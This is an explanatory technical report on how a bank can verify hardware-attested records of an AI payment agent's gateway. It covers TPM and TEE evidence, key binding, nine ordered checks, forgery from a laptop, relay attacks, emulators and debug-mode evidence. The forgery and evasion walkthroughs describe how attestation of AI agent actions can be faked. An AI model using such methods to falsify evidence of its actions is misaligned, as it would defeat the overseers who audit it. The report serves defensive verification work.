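A TPM doesn't prevent or reveal an altered decision. An administrator can attach a debugger to the running gateway and change "deny" to "allow", and the next quote will still match the reference values. With SEV-SNP or TDX, the gateway's memory is encrypted, and an administrator can't alter it from the host undetected.

That protection doesn't stop an administrator who can log in to the guest virtual machine from attaching the same debugger there. This is a serious problem in the payment case because the company the bank doubts also configures the guest. The TEE report protects the bank only if the measured software gives the company no way to log in or run extra commands. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* recommends a minimal guest operating system to give attackers fewer ways in, which should also make it easier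 to check that the company has no such access.

Intel's older SGX technology has a narrower boundary, which encloses one process and excludes the main operating system. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to use for complex AI software, though it requires trusting a whole operating system.

AgenTrust's medium-assurance tier includes the virtual TPMs that Azure, AWS and Google Cloud provide with rented machines. A virtual TPM is software, and if the cloud host runs it outside a TEE, the host can alter its registers. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) proposes running the virtual TPM inside the protected virtual machine and putting a hash of its endorsement key in AMD's hardware report. A verifier can then trace the virtual TPM's quotes back to the processor.

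The table below assumes that the hardware evidence is tied to the record and that the bank checks it properly. "Hardware-held key" means a key in a keystore, with no evidence about the program using it.

| Adversary | Software signature | Hardware-held key | TPM quote | TEE report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without the key | Stops forged or edited records | Stops forged or edited records | Stops forged or edited records | Stops forged or edited records |
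| Thief of a software key | Stops nothing, because the thief can sign as the company | Leaves no key file to copy, but an intruder may still use the key on the machine | Exposes records signed away from the attested machine | Exposes records signed outside the attested guest |
| Rogue administrator | Stops nothing | Stops copying of the key, but the administrator can have false records signed | Exposes altered software that startup measured, but not later changes in memory | Stops tampering from the host, but not from a login inside the guest |
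| Cloud host | Stops nothing | Stops copying of the key from a physical chip, but not from a virtual TPM the host runs | Exposes altered startup software if the TPM is physical | Stops the host reading or silently changing memory, but not shutting the guest down |
| Person with physical possession | Stops nothing if the key is readable on disk | Makes extracting the key harder | Makes faking measurements harder | Makes reading memory harder, but invasive attacks fall outside the design |
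| Chip maker | Doesn't rely on the maker's certificates | Relies on the maker not to keep or leak keys | Relies on the maker not to certify a fake TPM | Relies on the maker not to certify a fake processor |

None of the hardware methods protects the bank from a dishonest chip maker, which could issue a certificate for a key held by ordinary software. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that collusion is less likely when the chip maker and the cloud operator are separate companies. The group, which publishes the TPM specification, also notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. In that case, the customer may depend on one company for both the machine and the certificate used to show that the machine is genuine.

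### Measuring a model's weights

An attestation report can correctly describe the virtual machine and the GPU without showing which model the company ran. The software usually loads the weights from a disk or remote storage after startup, so the launch digest is the same for any model. The company could therefore start the approved image and load a cheaper model or a tampered copy.

To attest the model, a measured program has to hash the weights and place the result where the hardware will sign it. The launch measurement could cover a small loader that copies the weights into protected memory, hashes them there, records the hash, and passes the same bytes to the GPU. The loader shouldn't hash the file on disk and then read it again, because the host could swap the file between the two reads.

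On TDX, the loader can extend one of the runtime registers with the hash. On SEV-SNP, it can use a virtual TPM inside the guest or the report data field. That field holds only 64 bytes, so Asad and colleagues describe writing the claims in a separate document and putting the document's hash in the field. That document could include a model's name and weight hash. In both cases, the processor itself doesn't examine the weights, so the evidence is only as reliable as the loader, and the bank needs reference values for both the loader and the weights.

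Another method extends the launch measurement to the disk's contents. The publisher builds a Merkle tree over the disk and puts its root hash on the kernel's command line, which the launch digest covers. The kernel then checks each block when reading it and rejects any that have changed. This avoids hashing hundreds of gigabytes before the model can start, but every new version of the weights changes the launch digest. The method also works only if the weights are on the protected disk and the software can't load others from elsewhere.

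In Nvidia's design, the model's owner encrypts the weights, and a key service outside the machine releases the decryption key only after checking the attestation. The main purpose is to prevent theft, but the owner also gets evidence of which environment received the key. The bank can't infer from this that the model answered a particular request, because the same environment might have loaded a second, unencrypted model. The bank would need to know that the measured software doesn't allow that.

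Hashing a model's weights each time it loads is practical. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 140 GB. At 2 GB per second, a reasonable speed for one modern processor core, hashing it would take about 70 seconds, and the work could be split across several cores.

Choosing the reference value takes more thought because companies often convert weights to a smaller number format to save memory, which changes the hash even though the model keeps its name. Small add-on weights can also change a model's behavior without changing the main file, so the loader has to measure them too. For a hosted model, the party running the servers has to supply all of this evidence.

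### What protection costs

A company that only wants evidence about its payment policy can run the gateway in a CPU TEE and leave the model where it is. The larger costs arise when it runs the model in confidential mode as well. Published measurements vary widely:

| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel Xeon Gold 6530 socket with TDX | Llama 2, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 5.5 to 10.7% overhead compared with no virtual machine |
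| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 on Azure | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4 to 7.5% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX on Google Cloud | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% lower throughput, 21.8% longer wait for the first token |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX on Google Cloud | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% lower throughput, 27.8% longer wait for the first token |
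| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with TDX | Qwen3-8B on unmodified serving software | 34 to 39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with TDX | Qwen2.5-72B on patched software, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | Under 1% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with TDX | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 13% longer per step |

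The table's throughput figures for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) differ from the 17.7 and 21.1 percent in the paper because the paper divides the gap between normal and confidential throughput by the confidential result. The table uses the normal result as the divisor, as the other studies do.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's calculations. The delay comes mainly from communication, because each instruction the CPU submits to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 submissions per generation step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. Grouping the submissions removes much of this delay.

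The 34 to 39 percent penalty had a related cause. The unmodified software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy, and a software patch removed the wait. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that software can't eliminate. Asad and Grunseid cut the MiniMax penalty from about 3 percent to 1.5 percent by using four GPUs instead of eight, and kept 94 percent of the speed. But with answers of only 256 tokens, the penalty on eight GPUs rose to about 14 percent.

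Wang and colleagues didn't trace the source of their slowdown, so it's unclear how much software improvements would have reduced it. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity on similar single-H100 systems. In their tests, the larger model reached its maximum throughput at a lower load in confidential mode. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the penalty on an H200 shrinks as batches and inputs grow, which agrees with the H100 results of Chrapek and colleagues.

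Some of these researchers may have an interest in reporting low overheads. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Intel supported Chrapek and colleagues' study and supplied hardware. But both teams published unfavorable results. On two processor sockets, Chrapek and colleagues measured overheads of 12 to 24 percent for TDX and up to 230 percent for SGX, which they attributed largely to poor support for placing data near the processor that needs it.

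Hardware support is a firmer limit than speed. Older Nvidia GPUs such as the A100 have no confidential mode. The H100 has one, but it doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links, but their confidential mode still blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so a model spread over several machines has to send its data through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard for attaching devices to protected virtual machines to allow direct transfers, but the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet available for the system they tested.

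## How is a record tied to attested hardware and checked?

The payment company could show the bank a genuine attestation report and a validly signed record that have nothing to do with each other. The report might describe a server in Frankfurt, while somebody wrote the record on a laptop. The bank therefore needs a binding, a cryptographic link between this record and this hardware evidence.

### Binding a key or a record

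A gateway can use the 64 bytes of report data in an attestation report to bind its signing key or a single record.

For key binding, the gateway generates a key pair inside the TEE at startup, hashes the public key, and requests a report that contains the hash. It then signs every record with the private key, which never leaves protected memory. For record binding, the gateway hashes one finished record together with a nonce, a random number that nobody uses twice, and requests a report containing the result:

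`key binding: report_data = H(public_key)`

`record binding: report_data = H(record_hash || nonce)`

With key binding, the report shows that the measured gateway presented this public key, and the signature shows that someone with the private key signed the record. To conclude that the gateway signed it, the bank also has to know that the gateway's code generates the key itself, keeps it secret, and won't sign records written by anyone else. With record binding, the processor's own signature covers the record's hash, so the gateway doesn't need a signing key.

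*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for signed receipts from AI models running in TEEs and specifies key binding for two platforms. The first is AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines whose reports AWS's own hardware signs. There, the user-data field has room for the whole 32-byte public key. On TDX, the software fills the 64 bytes with a SHA-512 hash of several items, including the signing key, the key that protects the network connection, and a nonce. Tsyrulnikov also forbids using the signing key for anything except receipts. If the gateway also used it for login tokens, an attacker might obtain a signature on a token and pass it off as a signature on a receipt.

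Key binding takes much less work than record binding because it needs only one hardware report per startup, after which each record gets an ordinary software signature. Record binding needs a hardware report for every record. If a TPM quote takes about as long as the 341-millisecond signatures in Sambrook and Sovio's tests, the three calls in the payment case would need about a second, and a company whose agents made 10,000 calls a day would use 57 minutes of TPM time daily. The bank would also have to supply a nonce while the agent waited, which is reasonable for a large payment but not for thousands of routine lookups.

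In return, record binding gives more detailed evidence than key binding, where every record relies on a report that may be hours old. A quote made for one record shows the registers and firmware version at that moment, so it can reveal software that the machine measured after the gateway started. Record binding also leaves no gateway key to steal, whereas a thief who extracted a bound key could sign false records until the bank stopped accepting it. A company could compromise by putting h_3, the last hash in the session's chain, into a single report covering all three calls.

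A TPM does not isolate the gateway from its administrator, who can write a false record and request a quote over its hash, or read a bound private key from the gateway's memory. A TEE has the same problems if the company can log in to the guest.

The documentation of *cMCP* describes the gateway's signing key as bound to the TEE. The gateway's digest of its startup measurements goes into the report data or, on a TPM, into a certified storage slot in the chip. The documentation doesn't specify whether this digest includes the signing key. If neither the digest nor anything else in the report covers the key, the report can't show which key the gateway created. A bank should check this before it relies on the records.

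### The checks in order

Suppose the company gives the bank the record, the processor's report, the certificates and the full audit log. On an AMD machine with key binding, a complete check has nine steps:

| Check | What the bank does | What an attacker gains if the bank skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Endorsement chain and revocation | Follows the certificates to its own copy of AMD's root and looks for revoked ones | Can sign an invented report with a homemade key or a stolen chip key |
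| 2. Evidence signature | Verifies the report with the chip's public key | Can edit the measurement or report data in a genuine report |
| 3. Firmware version | Compares the versions in the report with the oldest it accepts | Can run old firmware and break into the TEE through a published flaw |
| 4. Measurement | Compares the measurement in the report with the reference value | Can run an altered gateway on a genuine processor |
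| 5. Binding | Hashes the record's public key and compares the result with the report data | Can attach somebody else's genuine report to a forged record |
| 6. Record signature | Verifies the record with the key from check 5 | Can change "denied" to "allowed" in a genuine record |
| 7. Freshness | Checks the nonce, the ages of the report and record, and whether it has seen the record before | Can reuse an old record or rely on an outdated report |
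| 8. Policy hash | Compares the record's policy hash with that of the approved policy and reads the enforcement mode | Can run the approved gateway with a policy that allows any payment |
| 9. Audit chain | Recomputes the chain and compares it with the last hash and length in the record | Can supply an altered or shortened log with a genuine record |

The order matters because later checks use values that earlier ones established. The certificates authenticate the chip's key, which authenticates the report, which in turn authenticates the gateway's key. A bank that starts with check 6, using whatever public key the record contains, is relying on the record itself for evidence that the key is genuine.

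Tsyrulnikov requires software to check the signature on an AIR receipt first, and forbids decoding the contents until the signature passes. This presumably keeps a malformed file from exploiting a flaw in the decoder. The order is safe because the receipt doesn't contain its own public key, so the checker has to get the key from another source, such as the attestation report.

Check 4 is easy to get wrong when the record carries its own copy of the measurements. Tsyrulnikov requires every register value in a receipt to match the signed report byte for byte, but the software that writes the receipt decides which registers to include. On TDX, AIR requires three registers, which describe the platform, and makes the registers that identify the application optional. A company running an altered application could leave those out, and the remaining values would still match. The bank therefore needs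 its own list of required registers. It also has to judge whether the values are acceptable, because a match shows only that the software copied them correctly from the report.

The policy check depends on when the gateway measured the policy. The June release page for *cMCP* claimed that no code ran before this measurement. The later documentation claims only that the gateway measures the policy before the first call, which is more plausible, since a program has to run to measure anything. The gateway also requests new attestation when it loads a new policy. If the company changed its policy at noon, a report from that morning would not show which policy applied to an afternoon payment.

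### A forgery from a laptop

Suppose a fraudster with an ordinary laptop wants the bank to believe that an approved gateway allowed the €40,000 payment. The fraudster first needs the approved measurement, which isn't secret. The gateway's publisher may list it, and every genuine record contains it.

The fraudster then writes a TRACE-style record that names AMD SEV-SNP as the platform and includes the copied measurement. It also includes the approved policy's hash, the enforcement mode "enforce", the hash of an invented log with three allowed calls, and the appraisal "affirming". The fraudster generates a key pair, puts the public key in the confirmation-key field, converts the record to canonical form, and signs it with the private key.

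A simple checking program could report six successful checks on the record without examining anything that a chip had signed. The signature verifies against the public key in the record because the laptop has the matching private key. The format is correct, the measurement equals the reference value, the policy hash equals the approved one, the invented log matches its hash, and the issue time is a minute ago.

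The full procedure stops at check 1, because the record comes with no certificates and no report. The fraudster could improve the forgery by copying a genuine report from another record, or by renting an SEV-SNP machine and running an altered gateway on it. If the bank ran the first six checks on each version, it would get these results:

| Check | Record alone | Record with a copied report | Altered gateway on a rented machine |
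|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement chain | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Evidence signature | Nothing to check | Passes | Passes |
| Firmware version | Nothing to check | Passes | Passes |
| Measurement | Nothing signed to compare | Passes | **Fails** |
| Binding | Nothing to check | **Fails** | Passes |
| Record signature | Passes with the record's own key | Passes with the record's own key | Passes |

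The copied report contains the hash of the genuine gateway's public key, which doesn't match the hash of the laptop's key. Editing the report data would invalidate AMD's signature. If the fraudster put the genuine gateway's public key in the record instead, the binding check would pass, but the laptop couldn't produce a signature that matched that key.

The altered gateway on the rented machine can put any key in the report data, so the binding check passes but the measurement check fails. If the machine loads the gateway from an unmeasured disk, the measurement check also passes and the forgery succeeds.

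Tsyrulnikov warns that the measurement field in a receipt looks like hardware evidence, but the software wrote and signed it, so a checker that calls it verified without consulting the attestation report is misrepresenting it. Tsyrulnikov also warns that someone who breaks into the software might steal its signing key, obtain a report for a different machine, and put that report's hash in new receipts. The signature and hash checks would pass, and only the binding check would fail, because the new report wouldn't contain the stolen key.

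### Getting hold of the report

The sample v0.1 record in AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026) contains neither the processor's hardware report nor the report's hash. The bank would need that report to check the runtime field, and the company may be the only party that has it. The same page says nobody has to contact the issuer to check a record, but that can't be true of the runtime field in this sample.

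It's less clear whether the report comes with a record under v0.2, the version cMCP now uses. The gateway's documentation lists the most-used fields, and a raw report isn't among them. But Siddique says anyone can check a record offline against the hardware root of trust, which would require the report to be in the record or in an accompanying file. The verification command also lets users name a certificate authority they trust for TPMs, which makes sense only if the command receives TPM evidence. The bank should ask for the report when it agrees terms with the company, because asking after a disputed payment may be too late.

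Whom the bank has to trust depends on what it receives:

| What the bank receives | What it can check about the hardware | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| A record and the raw report | Everything in checks 1 to 5 | The chip maker and the source of the reference values |
| A record with the report's hash, as in AIR | Whether a report supplied later is the right one, and then everything in checks 1 to 5 | The same parties, and whoever is supposed to keep the report |
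| A record and a result signed by an outside verifier | The verifier's signature, and whether the result covers the record's key | The verifier, the chip maker and the source of the reference values |
| A record that describes itself as "affirming" | Nothing | The company |

As printed, the TRACE sample belongs in the last row. A result signed by an outside verifier is better, but it has to identify the key or record it covers. Otherwise the company could obtain one good result and attach it to any record.

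The command for checking a cMCP record, `cmcp verify`, requires only the record file. According to its summary, it checks the signature, format, freshness and audit chain, along with any approved hashes and trusted keys that the user supplies. The summary doesn't specify what the command reports about the signature if the user supplies no trusted key. Each record contains its own public key, so the command could still check the signature, and the laptop forgery would pass that check. Unless the output separately confirms a hardware report, the bank should take a pass without a trusted key to mean only that the record hasn't changed since somebody signed it.

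Supplying a key helps only if the key came from a good source. If the company emails the key, the bank gets no more assurance than a software-only signature provides. If the bank took the key from a report that passed checks 1 to 5, the key belongs to the measured gateway.

None of the command's listed options lets the user enter an approved measurement. The gateway has an optional setting called `expected_measurement`, but the company controls the configuration file that contains it. The setting could help the company notice its own deployment mistakes, but the bank would still have to make the comparison itself. Siddique reports that the project had tested its SEV-SNP and TDX verifiers on genuine evidence, one report from an Azure machine and one from Google Cloud, but had not yet done the same for TPMs.

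### Freshness and relayed evidence

By default, cMCP treats an attestation report as current for 24 hours. If the gateway starts at 9 a.m. on Monday and the agent pays the supplier at 8:30 a.m. on Tuesday, the record relies on a report that is 23.5 hours old. When a report expires, the default is to "fail closed", but a company can choose to receive only a warning.

A shorter window would limit how long the bank accepted a stolen gateway key, a revoked chip certificate, or firmware with a newly discovered flaw, but it wouldn't help the bank detect an attack on the running program. If someone exploited a flaw in the gateway at 10 a.m. on Monday, a report requested a minute before the payment would still show the approved launch measurement. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* treats launch-time attestation as well established but continuous attestation of running systems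 as largely undefined.

The 24-hour window also does not help with a dispute that starts late. The bank asks its questions six weeks after the payment, when a one-day maximum age would reject every honest record from the payment date. The bank needs to know whether the report was current when the agent paid. The record's issue time is weak evidence of this because it comes from the gateway's clock. Tsyrulnikov notes that a Nitro enclave has no clock of its own and uses the host's, so whoever administers the host can probably change it. A compromised gateway can also sign records in advance and release them later.

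A nonce gives the bank better evidence of when the gateway signed a record. If the bank sends a random number with its approval of the payment and later finds that number in the signed record, the gateway must have signed after receiving it. The bank has to choose the number, because one chosen by the gateway wouldn't show anyone when it signed. Even then, the nonce convinces only the bank, because an auditor who arrives six weeks later doesn't know when the bank chose the number, or whether the bank and the company agreed on it beforehand. To convince the auditor, the company needs an outside timestamp or an entry in a transparency log, made at the time of the payment.

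The company might also present one genuine record as evidence for two payments. AIR gives each receipt a unique 16-byte identifier, so the bank can keep a list of identifiers it has seen and reject repeats. The receipts also have sequence numbers, but Tsyrulnikov tells verifiers not to rely on them to detect repeats, because compromised software can write any number.

A fresh nonce doesn't prevent a relay attack. Suppose the company runs an altered gateway on server A and the approved gateway on server B. The bank sends a nonce to server A, which passes it to server B. Server B returns a genuine report containing the nonce, and server A forwards the report to the bank. The certificates, signature, measurement and nonce are all valid, but the bank is connected to the altered gateway.

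Key binding prevents server A from signing records as server B, because the private key stays in server B's protected memory. To protect a live connection, the attestation report must also cover something specific to that connection. *Integration of Remote Attestation with Key Negotiation and Key Distribution mechanisms* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a claim that links the attested environment, its public keys and a session identifier. AIR's formula for TDX includes the connection's public key, which serves the same purpose.

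Record binding prevents relaying only if the approved gateway does not request reports for outsiders. If server B will obtain a report over any hash it receives, server A can send B the hash of a false record and get back genuine hardware evidence for that record. The bank therefore needs to know that the measured software requests reports only for records it has written.

### Two drafts on receipts and actions

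AIR and *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) both propose ways to link an application's records to evidence about its platform. Both are individual drafts submitted to the IETF, and neither is a standard.

An AIR receipt covers one request to one model. It contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the attestation report, and is usually smaller than one kilobyte. Tsyrulnikov states that a receipt is evidence for someone to judge. It doesn't establish that a TEE was involved until a verifier has separately appraised the platform. Software that has checked only the receipt must report this and may not describe the result as proof of a TEE.

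The draft also specifies how far a reader can confirm each field. The software supplies the model's name and the issue time, and the reader has no independent way to confirm them. Anyone with the original request can confirm its hash, and anyone with a reference value can compare the model's hash against it. A reader needs the validated attestation report to confirm the measurements. The receipt contains no information about a GPU, even if one did most of the computation.

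A receipt counts as proof of a TEE only if the report whose hash it contains carries the signing key and the measurements. Cyntrisec, the company behind AIR, has written a reference implementation that meets this requirement on Nitro but not yet on TDX. On TDX, the receipt refers to a report from startup, but the key is in a different report. The bank could find both reports genuine and still have no proof that they describe the same virtual machine. The draft therefore treats Cyntrisec's own TDX receipts as signed logs with no proof of a TEE.

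Sokolov's draft deals with actions instead of model outputs, so it's closer to the bank's question. An action evidence package contains hashes of the authority for an action, the action itself, its outcome and the related platform evidence, and can include the hash of the previous record. In Sokolov's example, a person authorizes an agent to pay one named supplier, up to a fixed amount and before a deadline. The gateway records hashes of that authorization, the payment instruction and the payment service's response.

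A verifier then judges both the platform and the package, or two verifiers divide the work. The bank separately decides whether the payment is authorized by checking the supplier, the amount, the deadline, and whether the company has already used the action's identifier. Sokolov keeps these decisions separate because an approved gateway on sound hardware can still report an unauthorized payment. The platform could pass every check even though the company's €40,000 transfer exceeded the €10,000 limit.

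The package includes a hash of the platform evidence, while Sokolov's prototype, which uses an emulated TPM, puts a hash of the record in the quote. A record and a quote can't each contain a hash of the other in full, because each would have to be finished before the other. One solution is to have the record cite an earlier appraisal of the platform and then have a new quote cover the finished record.

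AIR is closer to practical use than Sokolov's draft. It fixes the type and encoding of every field and rejects unknown fields, so two programmers can write compatible software from it. Sokolov hasn't chosen an encoding and asks the IETF working group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea. Neither format proves that an action had the reported effect. Sokolov says the draft doesn't make a self-reported outcome an independently observed fact.

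### Reading a verifier's result

Verifiers need a common way to report their findings. Under the IETF draft Attestation Results for Secure Interactions (AR4SI), a verifier rates separate aspects of a system, such as the programs it loaded. Each rating is a small whole number that falls into one of four tiers. "Affirming" is favorable, "warning" signals a possible problem, "contraindicated" advises against trusting the system, and "none" means that the verifier makes no assertion. EAR, a related IETF draft, defines a format for reporting these values along with an overall status.

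Sokolov ran a local copy of Veraison, an open-source verifier, on evidence from an emulated TPM. When the registers matched their reference values, Veraison assigned the executables a value of 2 (affirming). When they didn't match, the value was 33, in the warning tier, but the overall status was contraindicated. A bank that read only the value for executables would have seen a warning about evidence the verifier had rejected. When Sokolov altered one byte of the signed evidence, Veraison assigned every aspect a 99, and the overall status was again contraindicated.

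A value of 0 means the evidence was insufficient to reach a conclusion, and AR4SI advises treating it like a missing value. In Sokolov's successful run, every aspect except the executables had a 0. A favorable result can therefore rest on a single aspect of the system. The TRACE sample has only the word "affirming" and a link to the verifier's policy, so the bank should find out which aspects the verifier judged. AR4SI also has no tier for expired results. A result that was affirming on the day of the payment will still read "affirming" six weeks later, even if AMD has since revoked the chip's certificate.

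## What happens when developer-mode or simulated attestation is deployed?

A test setup can produce a record with the same fields as a hardware-backed one and an equally valid signature. If the payment company uses such a setup in production, the bank may think it has evidence about the gateway's code when it has only the company's word. The company might do this on purpose, but it could also happen by accident, because developers often need to run software without its full protection:

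| Setup | Why developers use it | What the bank receives |
|---|---|---|
| Developer mode with no hardware | To try the gateway on a laptop or in automated tests | A record with an ordinary software signature |
| An emulator that imitates a security chip | To test the attestation code, including failures that are hard to cause on a real chip | A record and a report in the right format, signed with a key held by an ordinary program |
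| A real TEE with debugging enabled | To find out why a program crashes in memory their usual tools can't read | A record and a genuine report about a program that wasn't fully protected |

### Running cMCP without hardware

When cMCP starts, it can look for supported hardware and choose its source of evidence automatically. The June 2026 documentation of *cMCP* gives the order as SEV-SNP, TDX, TPM and then software, with no condition on the last step. Under that order, if the company moved its gateway to a cheaper machine with no protected hardware, the gateway would fall back to software and keep approving payments and signing records. The company might not notice for months, because nothing would stop working.

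Under the stricter rule AgenTrust now documents, the gateway won't start if it finds no hardware, unless someone has set the environment variable `CMCP_DEV_MODE=1`. This is much better, because running without hardware now takes a deliberate step. However, new users who follow the project's quick-start guide set that variable, and a startup script copied from the guide will keep it. The guide's sample configuration also selects advisory mode, which doesn't block forbidden calls. A company that copied both into production would have no hardware evidence and no enforcement of its €10,000 limit.

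The new documentation also gives a different search order. The gateway now looks for an Azure confidential virtual machine, then a TPM, then SEV-SNP, then TDX, and uses the first it finds. If the company rented a TDX machine that also had a virtual TPM, automatic detection would apparently choose the lower-rated TPM, and the company would get weaker evidence than it was paying for. Naming TDX in the configuration should avoid this.

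Developer mode created a more ordinary security problem in version 0.3.0. To make trials easier, it skips the bearer token, a secret that callers normally have to present. The gateway also accepted connections on every network interface by default, so anyone who could reach the machine over the network could send it tool calls. In the quick-start example, the caller supplies the session and workflow names, so a stranger could probably have used the payment agent's names. The gateway would then have signed an accurate record of calls that the agent never made.

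Version 0.4.0 refuses this combination. Without a token, developer mode accepts connections only from the same machine. AgenTrust still advises users to set the address explicitly, which is safe in both versions.

#### Recognizing a software-mode record

AgenTrust's documentation accurately describes a developer-mode record as "signed only (no hardware proof)", but the bank needs to see this in the record itself. AgenTrust's summary of the record's fields doesn't include a marker for software mode. The list of supported platforms for TRACE v0.1 on PyPI has no entry for software either, so it's unclear what a developer-mode gateway should write in the platform field.

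The summary of `cmcp verify` also doesn't specify whether the command rejects a software-mode record by default. The bank can find out by following the quick-start guide, which takes about ten minutes on a laptop, and running its own checks on the resulting record. If the record passes, the bank's checks aren't strict enough for production.

The name TRACE doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of record. In its August announcement, the Linux Foundation called TRACE a "hardware-enforced governance record". AgenTrust's FAQ describes every record as hardware-attested and signed with a key that never leaves the TEE, which can't be true in developer mode. Siddique is more careful, explaining that cMCP runs without special hardware and that "the same record" can be verified against the chip maker's root on real hardware. A supplier could truthfully tell the bank that it produces TRACE records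 for every payment even if none of them were hardware-attested.

The bank can't rely on a list of supported platforms either, as the platform name "opaque" shows. PyPI's page for TRACE v0.1 marks OPAQUE's own runtime as supported, and the June documentation of *cMCP* rates the runtime's assurance as high. But according to the same documentation, the code for it was a stub that always reported finding nothing. A cMCP record from that version naming "opaque" as its platform would have deserved suspicion, even though the name was on the list.

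### An emulator with a favorable verdict

Developer mode produces no hardware report, so a bank that requires one will reject its records. An emulator does produce a report. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested this kind of evidence in a simpler experiment than the one with Veraison.

Sokolov ran swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM, on one workstation. A simulated startup extended four of its registers, one of which held a made-up digest standing in for an AI model. Sokolov then created a record of an agent's action, hashed its outcome, and put the hash and a fresh nonce into a signed quote. A small verifier program checked the quote's signature and nonce and compared the registers with values recorded from the same setup in a good state.

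| What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Attested |
| Extended the model's register with a different digest | Contested |
| Answered a new nonce with the first quote | Expired |
| Presented a forged outcome with the first quote | Rejected |

The experiment worked as designed, but its small verifier marked a software emulator on a workstation as "attested". Sokolov defines the term as a successful check against both reference values and endorsements. The verifier didn't check endorsements, which is very likely why the emulator passed. A full verifier would have required a TPM manufacturer's certificate.

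Sokolov states that the verifier skipped this check and that the results support no conclusion about real hardware. The experiment is still a useful warning, because a company could easily build a similar verifier for testing and then use it in production.

The "contested" result also depended on Sokolov operating the emulator honestly. When Sokolov changed the digest, the register changed too, but a dishonest operator could load a different model and still extend the register with the approved digest. Measured boot limits this on a real server, but the operator of an emulator can start with empty registers, feed in the approved measurements one by one, and get the expected values without running any of the approved software. Anyone who controls the emulator can also copy its signing key, because the key is in ordinary memory or a file.

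A TEE's measurement is easy to reproduce without the hardware. According to Archestra's *attestable-mcp-server*, a catalog page for a server that runs in Intel SGX, users can build the code, run it on real or emulated hardware, and get the same measurements. This is useful because an outsider can calculate the reference value without owning an SGX machine or trusting the developer. But it also means that a matching measurement is no evidence of a real chip. Only Intel's signature on the quote, with its certificate chain, can provide that evidence.

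The server sends the quote and certificates when a client connects, so the client can check them before sending any data, but a client that demonstrates this check is still on the project's to-do list. A client that connects without checking gets no benefit from the hardware.

An endorsement check can also fail to detect an emulator if the verifier trusts the wrong root. The swtpm tools can create a local certificate authority and issue the emulator the same kind of certificate that a TPM manufacturer would issue. A tester might add this authority to the verifier's trusted list to make the endorsement check pass. If the tester forgets to remove it, the production verifier will accept any emulator with a certificate from that authority. The `--trusted-tpm-ca` option in cMCP's verification command needs similar care because it lets the user name a certificate authority to trust.

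### Debugging on genuine hardware

A genuine chip with debugging enabled is harder to spot. The certificates lead to the real AMD or Intel root, the signature is valid, and the report describes a real TEE. But the host may be able to read or change the protected memory, just as on an ordinary server.

Each platform indicates debugging in its own way:

| Platform | What debugging allows | How the evidence shows it |
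|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | A debugger on the machine can read and write the protected memory | A debug flag among the attributes in the quote |
| Intel TDX | The host can read and change the guest's memory and processor state | A debug flag among the guest's attributes in the quote |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The host can ask the Secure Processor to decrypt or replace guest memory | A debug flag in the report's policy field |
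| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The surrounding virtual machine can read the enclave's console output | Measurements that consist entirely of zeros |
| Nvidia GPUs | Profiling tools can run because the GPU relaxes some protections | A separate developer-tools mode, with a debug status in the results from Nvidia's attestation service |

On SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, the debug flag is separate from the measurement, so the approved gateway has the same measurement with debugging on or off. A bank that compares only the measurement will accept both. AWS's design is safer because it reports zeros in place of the measurement when debugging is on. Those zeros won't match any approved measurement, so a bank will reject the report even if it has never considered debugging.

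An SGX processor also gives a program different storage keys when debugging is on, so the program can't open data it saved in production. This protects secrets already on the machine, but it doesn't stop a remote service from sending new ones to a program under a debugger.

The IETF's Entity Attestation Token, the format TRACE uses, has a standard claim for debug status, called `dbgstat`. RFC 9711, the final version of the standard, defines five values:

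| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Enabled | Someone can use a debugging facility now |
| Disabled | Debugging is off now, but someone may have used it earlier |
| Disabled since boot | Debugging has been off since the system started |
| Disabled permanently | Only the manufacturer can turn debugging back on |
| Disabled fully and permanently | Nobody can turn debugging back on, including the manufacturer |

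*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, 2022), an earlier draft, already included the last two names. For the payment case, the most important difference is between "disabled" and "disabled since boot". If the status is only "disabled", an administrator could have changed the running gateway in the morning, switched debugging off, and let the agent pay the supplier in the afternoon.

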